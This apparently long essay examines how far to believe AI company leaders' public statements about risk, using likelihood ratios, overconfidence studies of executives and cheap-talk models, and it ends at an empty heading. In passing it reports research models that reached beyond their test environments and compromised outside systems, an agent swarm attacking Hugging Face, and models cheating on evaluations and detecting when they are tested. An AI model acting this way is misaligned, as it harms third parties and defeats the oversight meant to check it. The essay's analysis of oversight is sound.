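# How to weigh AI executives' public statements about risk and safety progress

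## Kinds of safety statements and what makes one informative

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. Their leaders speak publicly about the dangers of their own products, sometimes in drastic terms. In 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The companies also say they are handling the risks carefully.

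A safety statement is any public claim by an AI company's leader or staff about the risks of its systems or how well the company handles those risks. Some are warnings and others are reassurances. Legislators, investors, customers and ordinary users have to decide how much to believe them, usually without being able to check them.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified the incidents. The newest models are even harder to judge from outside because the companies have not released them. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* relays a November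 2026 Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic fear their internal models are becoming too powerful to use safely.

Published test results are less helpful than their volume suggests. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, companies tend to disclose that they evaluated their models for risks but describe little of their method, and seldom enough for anyone to repeat the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting problem: companies have the access needed to check the results but also a conflict of interest, and outsiders without that conflict often can't get access.

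Anthropic tried to address this in October 2026 by starting to give "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that the company also controls what goes into its own reports, which run to hundreds of pages. "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," he wrote. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singles out this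 line as the most telling in Amodei's essay.

### Five kinds of statement

A listener who cannot inspect the system can still ask what would show a statement to be false, and when that could happen. The answer depends on the kind of statement.

A claim of present fact reports something the company has done or that is already the case. By late August 2026 Google DeepMind had published an account of a test in which the Singapore AI Safety Institute used a private set of prompts to try to draw harmful content out of the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. That claim is true or false on the day the company makes it, and the institute could contradict it right away. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a second outside test of the same model that leaves even less room for doubt. The prompts and the model were both encrypted inside a sealed computing environment, and only the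 evaluator could decrypt and grade the answers. Neither test establishes that the model is safe, which is a further claim that needs its own support.

It takes longer to show that a forecast is wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discussed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a period ending in September 2027, such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If no takeover happens by then, that would not prove him wrong, because "could be capable" describes what a swarm would be able to do, and developers may have restrained capable swarms. To score the forecast fairly, someone would have to specify a test of the capability itself in advance.

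A commitment is tested when keeping it requires a company to give something up. In August 2025, xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. One week later, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model meant for coding. Because the rule specified a number, any reader could see the problem within a week.

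The vaguer a promise is, the longer people can argue about whether it was kept. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and in November the company signed agreements with four evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the pledge, while OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a different, weaker commitment. A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

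Other statements are opinions, some of which include a number. On a podcast in October 2025, Altman put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2%. No single outcome can refute that estimate. A catastrophe would not refute it because 2% events do happen, and the absence of one would fit both 2% and the 25% chance that Amodei gave the same year for things going "really, really badly" (though the two men may not have had the same event in mind). A long run of such estimates can be wrong as a set, and calibration studies measure this. A statement of opinion is also false if the speaker doesn't hold that opinion, which an internal message with a very different number would show.

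General reassurance is the hardest kind of safety statement to prove wrong. In July 2026 Mistral received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. It told Axios that businesses using its openly downloadable models "can build in the specific safety controls their context requires". That may be true, but a customer's failure to build in any controls wouldn't show that it couldn't have done so, and it is hard to think of an event that would count against the claim.

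These labels apply to individual sentences, and one document usually contains several kinds. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". That is a reassurance, and Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That is a commitment, but its trigger is the company's own belief. Finally, he announces that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, rightly reported the pause as news, since it is a present fact that a new release would contradict. A reader who judges the credibility of the essay as a whole will believe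 the reassurance because the pause is real.

### The likelihood ratio

A listener who knows what would refute a statement still has to judge how much to believe it today. To do that, the listener can ask how often the speaker would say the same thing if it were false.

A statement is informative when the speaker is more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

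likelihood ratio = (probability of the statement if true) ÷ (probability of the statement if false)

The listener then applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, by multiplying their prior odds by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

Suppose a listener thinks a safeguard is equally likely to hold or fail, and an executive says that it holds. Suppose also that the executive would say so 95% of the time if it did hold and 80% of the time if it did not. The statement is then about 1.19 times as likely if the safeguard holds as if it fails (0.95 ÷ 0.80). Out of 100 safeguards that hold and 100 that fail, the executive would vouch for 95 of the first group and 80 of the second, or 175 in all. Of those 175, 95 hold, which is about 54%, so the statement barely raises the listener's confidence from the initial 50%.

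If the executive vouches for a failing safeguard only 20% of the time, the ratio rises to 4.75. The executive then vouches for 95 good safeguards and 20 bad ones, so about 83% of the safeguards vouched for (95 out of 115) work. The executive's words are the same in both cases, as is the 95% rate of vouching for safeguards that work. The difference comes entirely from what the executive would have said about a safeguard that did not work, which a listener never hears.

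The same arithmetic applies to silence. The executive who vouches for 80% of failing safeguards would decline to vouch for only 5 good safeguards and 20 bad ones, so when the executive declines to vouch for a safeguard, the chance that it works drops to 20%. The absence of a reassurance that nearly everyone gives is therefore quite informative, even though its presence tells us little.

An executive who gives the 54% reassurance in ten interviews provides no more evidence than one who gives it once, because whatever led to the first statement also led to the other nine. A listener who treats the ten as independent and multiplies the odds by 1.19 for each will reach about 85%, when the evidence supports only 54%.

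If an executive would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger were real, the warning should not change anyone's mind, however alarming it sounds. The kind of statement matters because it affects how likely someone is to make it when it is false. Lying about a test that an outside institute ran is risky, so fewer people will do it. Anyone can offer a general reassurance without consequence, whether or not the system works, which makes it close to what economists call cheap talk.

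### Mistaken belief and misreporting

An executive who says that a failing safeguard works may be mistaken, or may know or suspect that it fails. A listener cannot tell which from the statement alone.

A small model separates them. When a safeguard fails, let *d* be the chance that the company's tests detect the failure, and *h* the chance that the executive admits a detected failure. Otherwise the executive says that the safeguard holds, so the probability of hearing "it holds" about a failing safeguard is 1 − *d* × *h*. Companies with very different values of *d* and *h* can have the same 80% probability. Each company in the table starts at that 80%, and the probability of hearing "it holds" about a working safeguard stays at 95%. The table shows how likely a listener who starts at even odds should think it is that the safeguard works after hearing "it holds", if the company's tests became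 perfect (*d* = 1) or its executive became perfectly candid (*h* = 1).

| Company | Belief now | With perfect tests | With perfect candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests, honest executive (*d* = 0.2, *h* = 1) | 54% | 100% | 54% |
| Perfect tests, evasive executive (*d* = 1, *h* = 0.2) | 54% | 54% | 100% |
| Some of both (*d* = 0.5, *h* = 0.4) | 54% | 61% | 66% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Punishing false statements does not make an honest executive's statements more informative when the company's tests are weak, because the executive already reports everything the company knows. If the executive is evasive, better tests do not help either. In the mixed case, which is probably the realistic one, neither remedy helps much on its own.

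There is plenty of evidence that the tests are weak. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built, and that good tests are hard to build. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to actual use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify.

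Misreporting leaves less public evidence, and the case for worrying about it rests more on motive. Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer competing on speed and market position has a structural conflict of interest when it decides whether its system is too risky to release. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. That pressure also makes the two failures harder to tell apart. If a manager trims a test and the trimmed test finds no problems, the executive who announces the result believes it. A penalty for knowingly false statements would not apply to that executive, because the pressure affected the test rather than the announcement.

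A company can also mislead by omission, publishing only true sentences but leaving readers with a belief that its staff do not share. It makes sense to count this as misreporting, since the company knows more than it discloses, but someone who checks each sentence separately will find nothing wrong.

Stronger tests can correct mistaken beliefs about safety, and so can outside experts who try things the company did not think of. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems before release that developers then fixed. Addressing misreporting requires either changing what speakers gain by it, such as through a legal penalty, or giving an outsider enough access to contradict them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building outside evaluation around verifying or falsifying the developer's own safety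 claims.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor can rule out. At the lower levels, the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company, and only at the top level can the auditor rule out serious deception. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. For now, then, an audit protects better against a company's honest mistakes than against deliberate deception.

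### Where the statements appear

Executives choose where to speak, and some of the main channels allow more checking than others. In an essay, the author picks the subject and nobody interrupts. An interviewer can press for a number or a date, though the answer is often vague. Legislators can question an executive who testifies and call them back later. A system card is the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* argues that the public can scrutinise such a document only if it shows, among other things, which version the company tested, which safeguards were on, what threshold the results were judged against, and how much doubt remained.

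Securities filings are the newest of these channels for the specialist AI companies. A company that sells shares to the public must give investors a prospectus, which has to describe what could go wrong with the business. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first company devoted solely to AI to sell shares to the public, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The penalty for a false statement depends on where it is made. Knowingly lying to Congress can be a crime, and investors can sue over a false prospectus. The usual penalty for a falsehood in an essay or interview is damage to the speaker's reputation, but securities law can also apply if the company's shares trade publicly.

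## How well calibrated executives are

Penalties for lying don't deter executives who believe their own false reassurances, and US securities law protects a good deal of sincere optimism. Listeners also need to know how often honest executives are wrong when they feel sure. Nobody has a long, scored series of safety forecasts from the heads of AI companies, but researchers have compared thousands of forecasts by executives in other industries with what happened.

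### Three forms of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that are usually all called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. An executive who believes that the company's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, when it stops 90%, is overestimating. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high among others. If the heads of five AI companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. Excessive precision is being too sure that you know the answer, such as by giving a narrow range of dates for an event that then falls outside it. Calibration studies mostly measure excessive precision.

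When overestimation rises, overplacement can fall. Moore and Healy report that on difficult tasks, people overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they do the reverse. This happens because people know a little about how they did and even less about how everyone else did. Suppose people expect to get 6 questions right on a ten-question quiz, but it is so hard that the typical score is 2. Each of them notices the difficulty and guesses that they scored 3. They know less about how others did, so their guess for everyone else stays closer to 6, at 5, say. They have overestimated their own score and still think they came out below average.

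Making advanced AI safe is hard, so if the pattern seen on hard tasks carries over, executives will overrate how well their own safeguards work without necessarily thinking themselves better than their rivals.

Excessive precision is more persistent than the other two errors. Someone can be too sure of a catastrophe as easily as too sure of safety, so a listener who corrects for this error should become less certain of both warnings and reassurances.

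### Finance chiefs and the stock market

The largest body of evidence on excessive precision in executives comes from a survey that Duke University ran every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, mainly of chief financial officers at American companies. Each gave an expected return over the coming year for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. Each also gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The range between the two is an 80% interval, so if the group were well calibrated, the actual return would fall inside their ranges 80% of the time.

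Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, compared more than 13,300 of these forecasts with actual market returns. Returns fell inside the forecast range 36.3% of the time, below it 30.5% of the time and above it 33.2% of the time, so excessive optimism can't explain the misses. The ranges were too narrow, spanning 14.5 percentage points on average, while the middle 80% of actual one-year returns since 1950 spanned 42.2.

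Difficulty turning hunches into percentages doesn't seem to explain finance chiefs' overconfidence. Ben-David and colleagues asked them to estimate, without a calculator, how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it annually (the answer is 20). Those who guessed badly gave intervals no narrower than the rest. Only 5% to 8% of the executives replied to a typical survey, but the researchers found no sign that overconfident ones were more likely to reply. Large firms were over-represented, and their finance chiefs did slightly better than those at small firms, so a more representative sample would probably have done a little worse. A separate study by Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki found almost exactly the same hit rate among Japanese chief executives.

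Finance chiefs were also overconfident about their own businesses, which they might be expected to judge much better than the stock market, since predicting the market isn't their job. Ben-David and colleagues found that the ranges finance chiefs gave for returns on their own firms' projects were too narrow against reasonable benchmarks. The executives who were most overconfident about the market tended to be overconfident about their own projects as well.

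Finance chiefs' stock market forecasts become better calibrated with experience but remain overconfident, even though newspapers report the market every day. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) covers 14,800 forecasts by finance chiefs who were followed individually over 12 years. Their central forecasts were right on average, and after the market landed outside someone's interval, that person's next interval was considerably wider. But they started out so overconfident that even the wider intervals were too narrow. In the earlier study, Ben-David and colleagues compared the uncertainty implied by each executive's range with that implied by stock option prices. When the executive's figure was lower, it was lower again in that person's next response, at least a year later, 98.3% of the time.

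### How much wider the intervals should be

A listener can turn the 36% into a correction. In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the middle 80% of outcomes lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, and the middle 36% lies within 0.47. So the finance chiefs drew a range that reached 0.47 standard deviations each way when it should have reached 1.28:

1.28 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 2.7

The executives' intervals should have been about 2.7 times as wide. That would have made the average range 39 points instead of 14.5, close to the estimate of 42.2 based on the market's history.

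The calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, that they centre on zero, and that the same multiple applies to everyone at all times. The last assumption is plainly false. The table groups the surveys by the VIX, a measure of the volatility investors expect, and adds one calm stretch in the middle of the decade. The last column repeats the calculation for each row.

| Surveys | Market below the range | Inside | Above the range | Widening needed |
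|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% | 2.7 times |
| Higher expected volatility | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% | 4.4 times |
| Lower expected volatility | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% | 1.9 times |
| June 2003 to November 2006 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% | 1.6 times |

The executives needed the largest correction when the future was hardest to predict. In the calm stretch, however, nearly all the misses fell on one side, because the market did better than the finance chiefs expected. Their ranges mostly needed to move upward rather than widen equally at both ends.

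Extreme outcomes can also be more common than a bell curve allows. Under one standard heavy-tailed alternative (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), the multiple rises from 2.7 to about 3.2. The thirteen thousand forecasts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because everyone in a given survey was predicting the same market and the one-year periods overlapped. Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the hit rate at 7.8 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 52%, and the multiple anywhere from 1.8 to 4.7.

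If an AI executive is 80% sure that a new safeguard will be ready in 12 to 24 months, widening that range by a factor of 2.7 around its midpoint gives roughly 2 to 34 months. Most of the added width belongs at the later end if projects like this one tend to run late. A single probability, such as Altman's 2% chance of catastrophe, has no range to widen, so a listener can only adjust it part of the way toward the probability they would have given without hearing it.

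### Why risky companies attract the overconfident

Founders overestimate their chances of success. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 new business owners. 81% put their own odds of success at 7 in 10 or better, and 33% put them at 10 in 10. Only 39% gave similar businesses odds of 7 in 10 or better. Some owners surely had better prospects than their competitors, but that can't be true of nearly all of them.

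In the same survey, owners who had prepared poorly were just as optimistic as those who had prepared well. A founder's confidence would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of good preparation, because the founder would express it either way. The owners had already committed to their businesses when they answered, which may have raised their confidence.

Leaders of risky firms are likely to be overconfident even if people in general judge the odds correctly, because people who overestimate the odds are more likely to start such firms. Suppose 1,000 people are considering the same kind of venture, which has a 20% chance of success. Half of them estimate the chance correctly, 250 put it at 10%, and 250 put it at 30%, so their average estimate is correct. If the venture is only worth starting at odds of 25% or better, only the 250 who estimated 30% will start it. Every founder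 is then overconfident, though their errors are no larger than those of the people who estimated 10%.

Promotion can also favor overconfident managers. In a model by Goel and Thakor, which Ben-David and colleagues describe, overconfident managers take bigger risks. Some fail and lose their jobs, others succeed and reach the top, and more cautious managers end up in the middle. Bernardo and Welch make a related evolutionary argument for why overconfidence persists among entrepreneurs.

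The argument is weaker for ventures that look hard from the start. Collins's *Overconfidence* describes research on market entry in which too few people entered when success appeared difficult, because they ranked themselves too low against the competition. Those who enter a hard market will still tend to be the most hopeful of the people who considered it, but the whole group is less hopeful to begin with. How the two effects balance is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a restaurant and an AI company.

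Selection could lead AI founders to sincerely overestimate the danger of AI, rather than underestimate it, and to have too much faith in their own ability to handle it. People who expected AI to produce only modest tools had less reason to start an AI company, so founders may overrate how powerful, and therefore how dangerous, AI will become. A founder who takes the danger seriously must also believe that the world is better off with their company in the race, and people who doubted that presumably tended to stay out.

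### Evidence from chief executives' own money

Malmendier and Tate judged chief executives' overconfidence by their actions rather than their survey answers. Companies pay executives partly in stock options, which let the holder buy shares later at a fixed price. A chief executive's salary, reputation and existing shares already depend on the company, so a cautious one would cash in an option once the shares had risen well above that price. Malmendier and Tate labelled chief executives as overconfident if they kept an option into its final year even though the shares stood at least 40% above the fixed price.

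*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005) found that overconfident chief executives' investment spending depended more heavily on how much cash the company had on hand. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008) found that the odds of an overconfident chief executive buying another company were 65% higher. Investors also liked these purchases less. The buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% around the announcement, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives.

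Malmendier and Tate found that, on average, holding on to the options did not beat cashing in and putting the money into the S&P 500. That counts against inside knowledge as a general explanation for why chief executives held on. An executive who has seen next year's products may have good reason to expect the share price to rise, but if such knowledge explained the pattern, holding on should have earned more. Any one executive may still have had some inside knowledge.

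In *CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting*, Hribar and Yang (2016) used option-holding and press coverage to identify overconfident chief executives, then examined their companies' earnings forecasts. These executives were more likely to issue a forecast at all, and their forecasts were more optimistic and more precise. Public forecasts are therefore a skewed sample of what executives think, because those with the most doubts are the most likely to keep quiet.

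Overconfidence may still be good for a company. Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found that between 1993 and 2003 firms with overconfident chief executives invested more in innovation and received more patents and patent citations. They also got more innovation from each dollar of research spending, but only in innovative industries, which certainly include AI. A board could reasonably want an overconfident chief executive, and shareholders might benefit. But that doesn't make the executive's forecasts more accurate, and people who own no shares could bear a large part of the losses from a bad forecast about AI safety.

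### From market returns to AI safety

The finance chiefs had ideal conditions for learning. They predicted a number, learned the answer within a year, and could forecast again the next quarter. When they improved, it was because their earlier forecasts had been wrong. Most safety forecasts are never clearly shown to be wrong. If no serious attack comes, an executive who vouched for a safeguard that would have failed against one sees the same result as an executive whose safeguard works.

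Forecasts of unlikely events take especially long to test. If an executive gives a 2% chance to each of a series of separate disasters whose true probability is 10%, 22 of those forecasts would have to resolve before there was a 90% chance that even one disaster had occurred to expose the mistake. Some of AI executives' dated predictions have come true and others have not, but a handful of predictions on different subjects is far too few to measure anyone's calibration.

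There is good reason to expect AI executives to be too sure of their safety forecasts, but very little reason to think that 2.7 is the right multiple for them. It could be higher, since the finance chiefs did worst in turbulent periods and AI is changing quickly. It could also be lower, since the finance chiefs did noticeably better when they forecast average returns over ten years. Those ranges spanned 9.4 percentage points against a historical 12.4, so they needed a much smaller correction. AI executives also know far more about their models than a finance chief knows about next year's stock market. That should improve their central estimate, but the finance chiefs' ranges for their own projects suggest it may not help them judge how far off that estimate could be.

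Companies could measure how well calibrated their executives are. Before each outside test of a safeguard, the executive responsible could write down an 80% range for the share of attacks it will stop. After a few years of frequent testing, the company could calculate how often the results fell within those ranges and compare that with the finance chiefs' 36%. This would cover only the failures that testers know how to look for, which is a serious limitation, but it would provide much more evidence than anyone has now.

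### Insiders and outsiders

If AI company staff hold unusual views, the difference between their views and everyone else's might be a rough measure of their bias.

Anthropic's staff have unusually high expectations of AI. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff, but only 39% of US adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, think that by then AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment. The groups have similar views about what AI can do today, but they differ on how fast it will improve and how much time it already saves. 59% of staff say that AI cuts a task to a quarter of its usual length or less, compared with 26% of the adults who use AI at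 work.

The two polls differed in their samples and answer options. According to Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the work, 1,334 employees answered an internal poll, while the 10,980 adults came from an online panel that the researchers weighted to match the population. Only the adults could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Even if 21% had answered "don't know" to the Nobel question and all of them had meant yes, the adults' figure would rise only to about 52%.

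The public may not be the best benchmark, since most people have little reason to follow AI closely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

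In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, half of the 80%.

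The 2030 and 2050 forecasts are for different events, so the gap between them doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are twenty years too early. A system could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant, so the same person could consistently expect the discovery by 2030 and AGI by 2050. The panel also includes industry leaders, so its members are not all outsiders.

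Even if two groups answered identical questions, a gap between their answers would not show which group is biased. Anthropic's staff may expect faster progress because they use better models every day, including unreleased ones. They may also have joined the company because they already expected fast progress, so the founder argument applies to them too. Both explanations are probably true, and the survey cannot separate their effects.

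Knowing about past misjudgments also seems to affect people's estimates. When METR (2026) surveyed several groups about how much AI had increased the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates. METR suspects that they had in mind earlier findings that people's sense of how much AI speeds them up can differ from the measured effect. METR's staff work with advanced AI for a living, so working closely with the technology does not always lead to high estimates.

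The outsiders' own record is a reason to be cautious about siding with them. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Both experts and superforecasters on the panel also moved closer to the insiders between mid-2025 and spring 2026, raising their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040.

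Two surprises don't establish a bias, but they make it hard to treat the slower forecasts as neutral. They are also evidence only about capabilities. Someone who correctly predicted that AI would improve quickly has earned some trust about how powerful the next model will be, but whether its safeguards will hold is a separate forecast. A person can underestimate the speed of AI progress, or predict it exactly, and still be far too confident about safety.

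## When costless statements carry information

An executive who judges the risks of AI perfectly may still want others to judge them differently. Listeners who suspect this will discount what the executive says, and an executive who expects the discount can exaggerate to compensate. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, the listener can't check it and it binds no one. Cheap talk can still carry information, but how much depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's.

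### A speaker with a known bias

Crawford and Sobel built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows a fact that a receiver does not, and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose the sender is an AI executive who knows exactly how safe a new system is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The receiver is a regulator, who knows only that every value on the scale is equally likely. After hearing the executive, the regulator decides how freely the company may deploy the system, also from 0 to 1, and wants that freedom to match the system's safety. The executive wants more freedom than that by an amount *b*, and the regulator knows it. Each side's loss grows with the square of the miss:

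regulator's loss = (action − safety)²

executive's loss = (action − safety − *b*)²

If *b* is 0.1 and the system's safety is 0.5, the regulator wants to act on 0.5, and the executive wants the regulator to act on 0.6.

The executive can't credibly report an exact number, because the executive always wants an action 0.1 higher than the one the regulator would choose knowing the truth. If the regulator took numbers at face value, the executive would report 0.6 for a system at 0.5. Once the regulator learned to subtract 0.1, the executive would add 0.2, and so on, and no amount of exaggeration would satisfy both.

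Statements can still be informative if they use broad categories, because a lie then has to be a big one. Suppose the executive says only "low" or "high", and both sides understand the dividing line to be 0.3. On hearing "low", the regulator knows that safety is between 0 and 0.3 and acts on the midpoint, 0.15. On hearing "high", the regulator acts on 0.65, the midpoint between 0.3 and 1. An executive whose system is at 0.2 would like the regulator to act on 0.3. Saying "low" falls short of that by 0.15, while saying "high" overshoots it by 0.35, so the executive tells the truth, but only because the lie would miss by more.

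At exactly 0.3, the executive wants the regulator to act on 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65. The line is stable there because the executive is indifferent between the two. If the line were at 0.5, the regulator would act on 0.25 or 0.75. An executive at 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, and so would call a low system high.

The same condition applies to every dividing line. If two neighbouring categories have widths *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the second is the safer one, the point halfway between their midpoints lies (*w*₂ − *w*₁) ÷ 4 above the line that separates them. An executive on that line is indifferent between the two categories only if this distance equals *b*, so each category must be 4*b* wider than the one below it.

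With *b* = 0.1, each category must be 0.4 wider than the last. Two categories fit on the scale, with widths of 0.3 and 0.7. Three would not fit, because even if the first had no width, the other two would need widths of 0.4 and 0.8. At *b* = 0.25, even two categories do not fit, because the second would have to be wider than the first by the whole length of the scale. The table applies the rule to several biases. Its last column uses a formula from *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) to calculate how much the best possible messages reduce the regulator's expected squared error.

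| Bias (*b*) | Most categories possible | Dividing lines | Reduction in the regulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

The categories get wider toward the safe end, so reassurances are vaguer than admissions. With *b* = 0.1, hearing "high" raises the regulator's estimate only from 0.5 to 0.65, while hearing "low" reduces it to 0.15. If the executive wanted the regulator to be more worried than the facts justify, warnings would be vaguer instead.

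On average, the bias doesn't move the regulator's action in the executive's favor. The regulator hears "low" 30% of the time and "high" 70% of the time, so the average action is 0.5, the same as if the executive always reported the exact truth. But the lost precision leaves both sides worse off. The executive's expected loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.010 if the regulator could rely on exact reports. A mildly biased executive therefore has a selfish reason to want a way to be believed, such as an outside audit.

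These figures are upper limits, because the two sides can also end up with no communication at all. If the regulator ignores everything the executive says, the executive has no reason to choose words carefully, and the regulator is then right to ignore them. Crawford and Sobel expected people to settle on the most informative arrangement instead. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, describes later support for that view from Chen, Kartik and Sobel, who ask whether a sender with the worst possible news would rather confess. An executive whose system is at 0 wants the regulator to act on 0.1. If the regulator ignores the executive, it acts on 0.5, so the executive would rather confess and have it act on 0. Under the two-message arrangement the regulator acts on 0.15, which the executive prefers to confessing because 0.15 is closer to 0.1 than 0 is.

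*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof that such categories exist and supplies a correct one, so the mathematical result stands. It is less certain that its assumptions fit public statements, since few are entirely free of consequences. Jiang treats costless lying as an extreme case but considers it relevant to company earnings forecasts, because a safe harbor in US law shields many statements about the future from private lawsuits.

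### Comparisons and second audiences

If an executive wants permission to release a system no matter how dangerous it is, the regulator learns nothing from hearing the executive call it safe, because the executive would say so either way. Comparisons can still be informative. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. Each product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. The seller earns the same from either product, so has no reason to lie about which is better. If the seller names the better one, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer benefits too.

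By the same logic, an executive who wants both of two models approved could be believable about which is safer, if the company doesn't have more at stake in one of them. Chung and Harbaugh tested a similar game and found that people mostly behaved as the theory predicts. When decision makers knew that an expert earned more from one option, they discounted a recommendation for it, but only partially.

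A second audience can also keep a speaker honest. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), describes a model by Farrell and Gibbons in which a speaker who would mislead either of two listeners in private tells the truth when both can hear. Suppose a chief executive would overstate a model's power to investors and understate it to a regulator. In public, a lie that helped with one audience could do as much harm with the other. But an executive who would be candid with a regulator alone may become evasive when investors are also listening.

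### What people do in the laboratory

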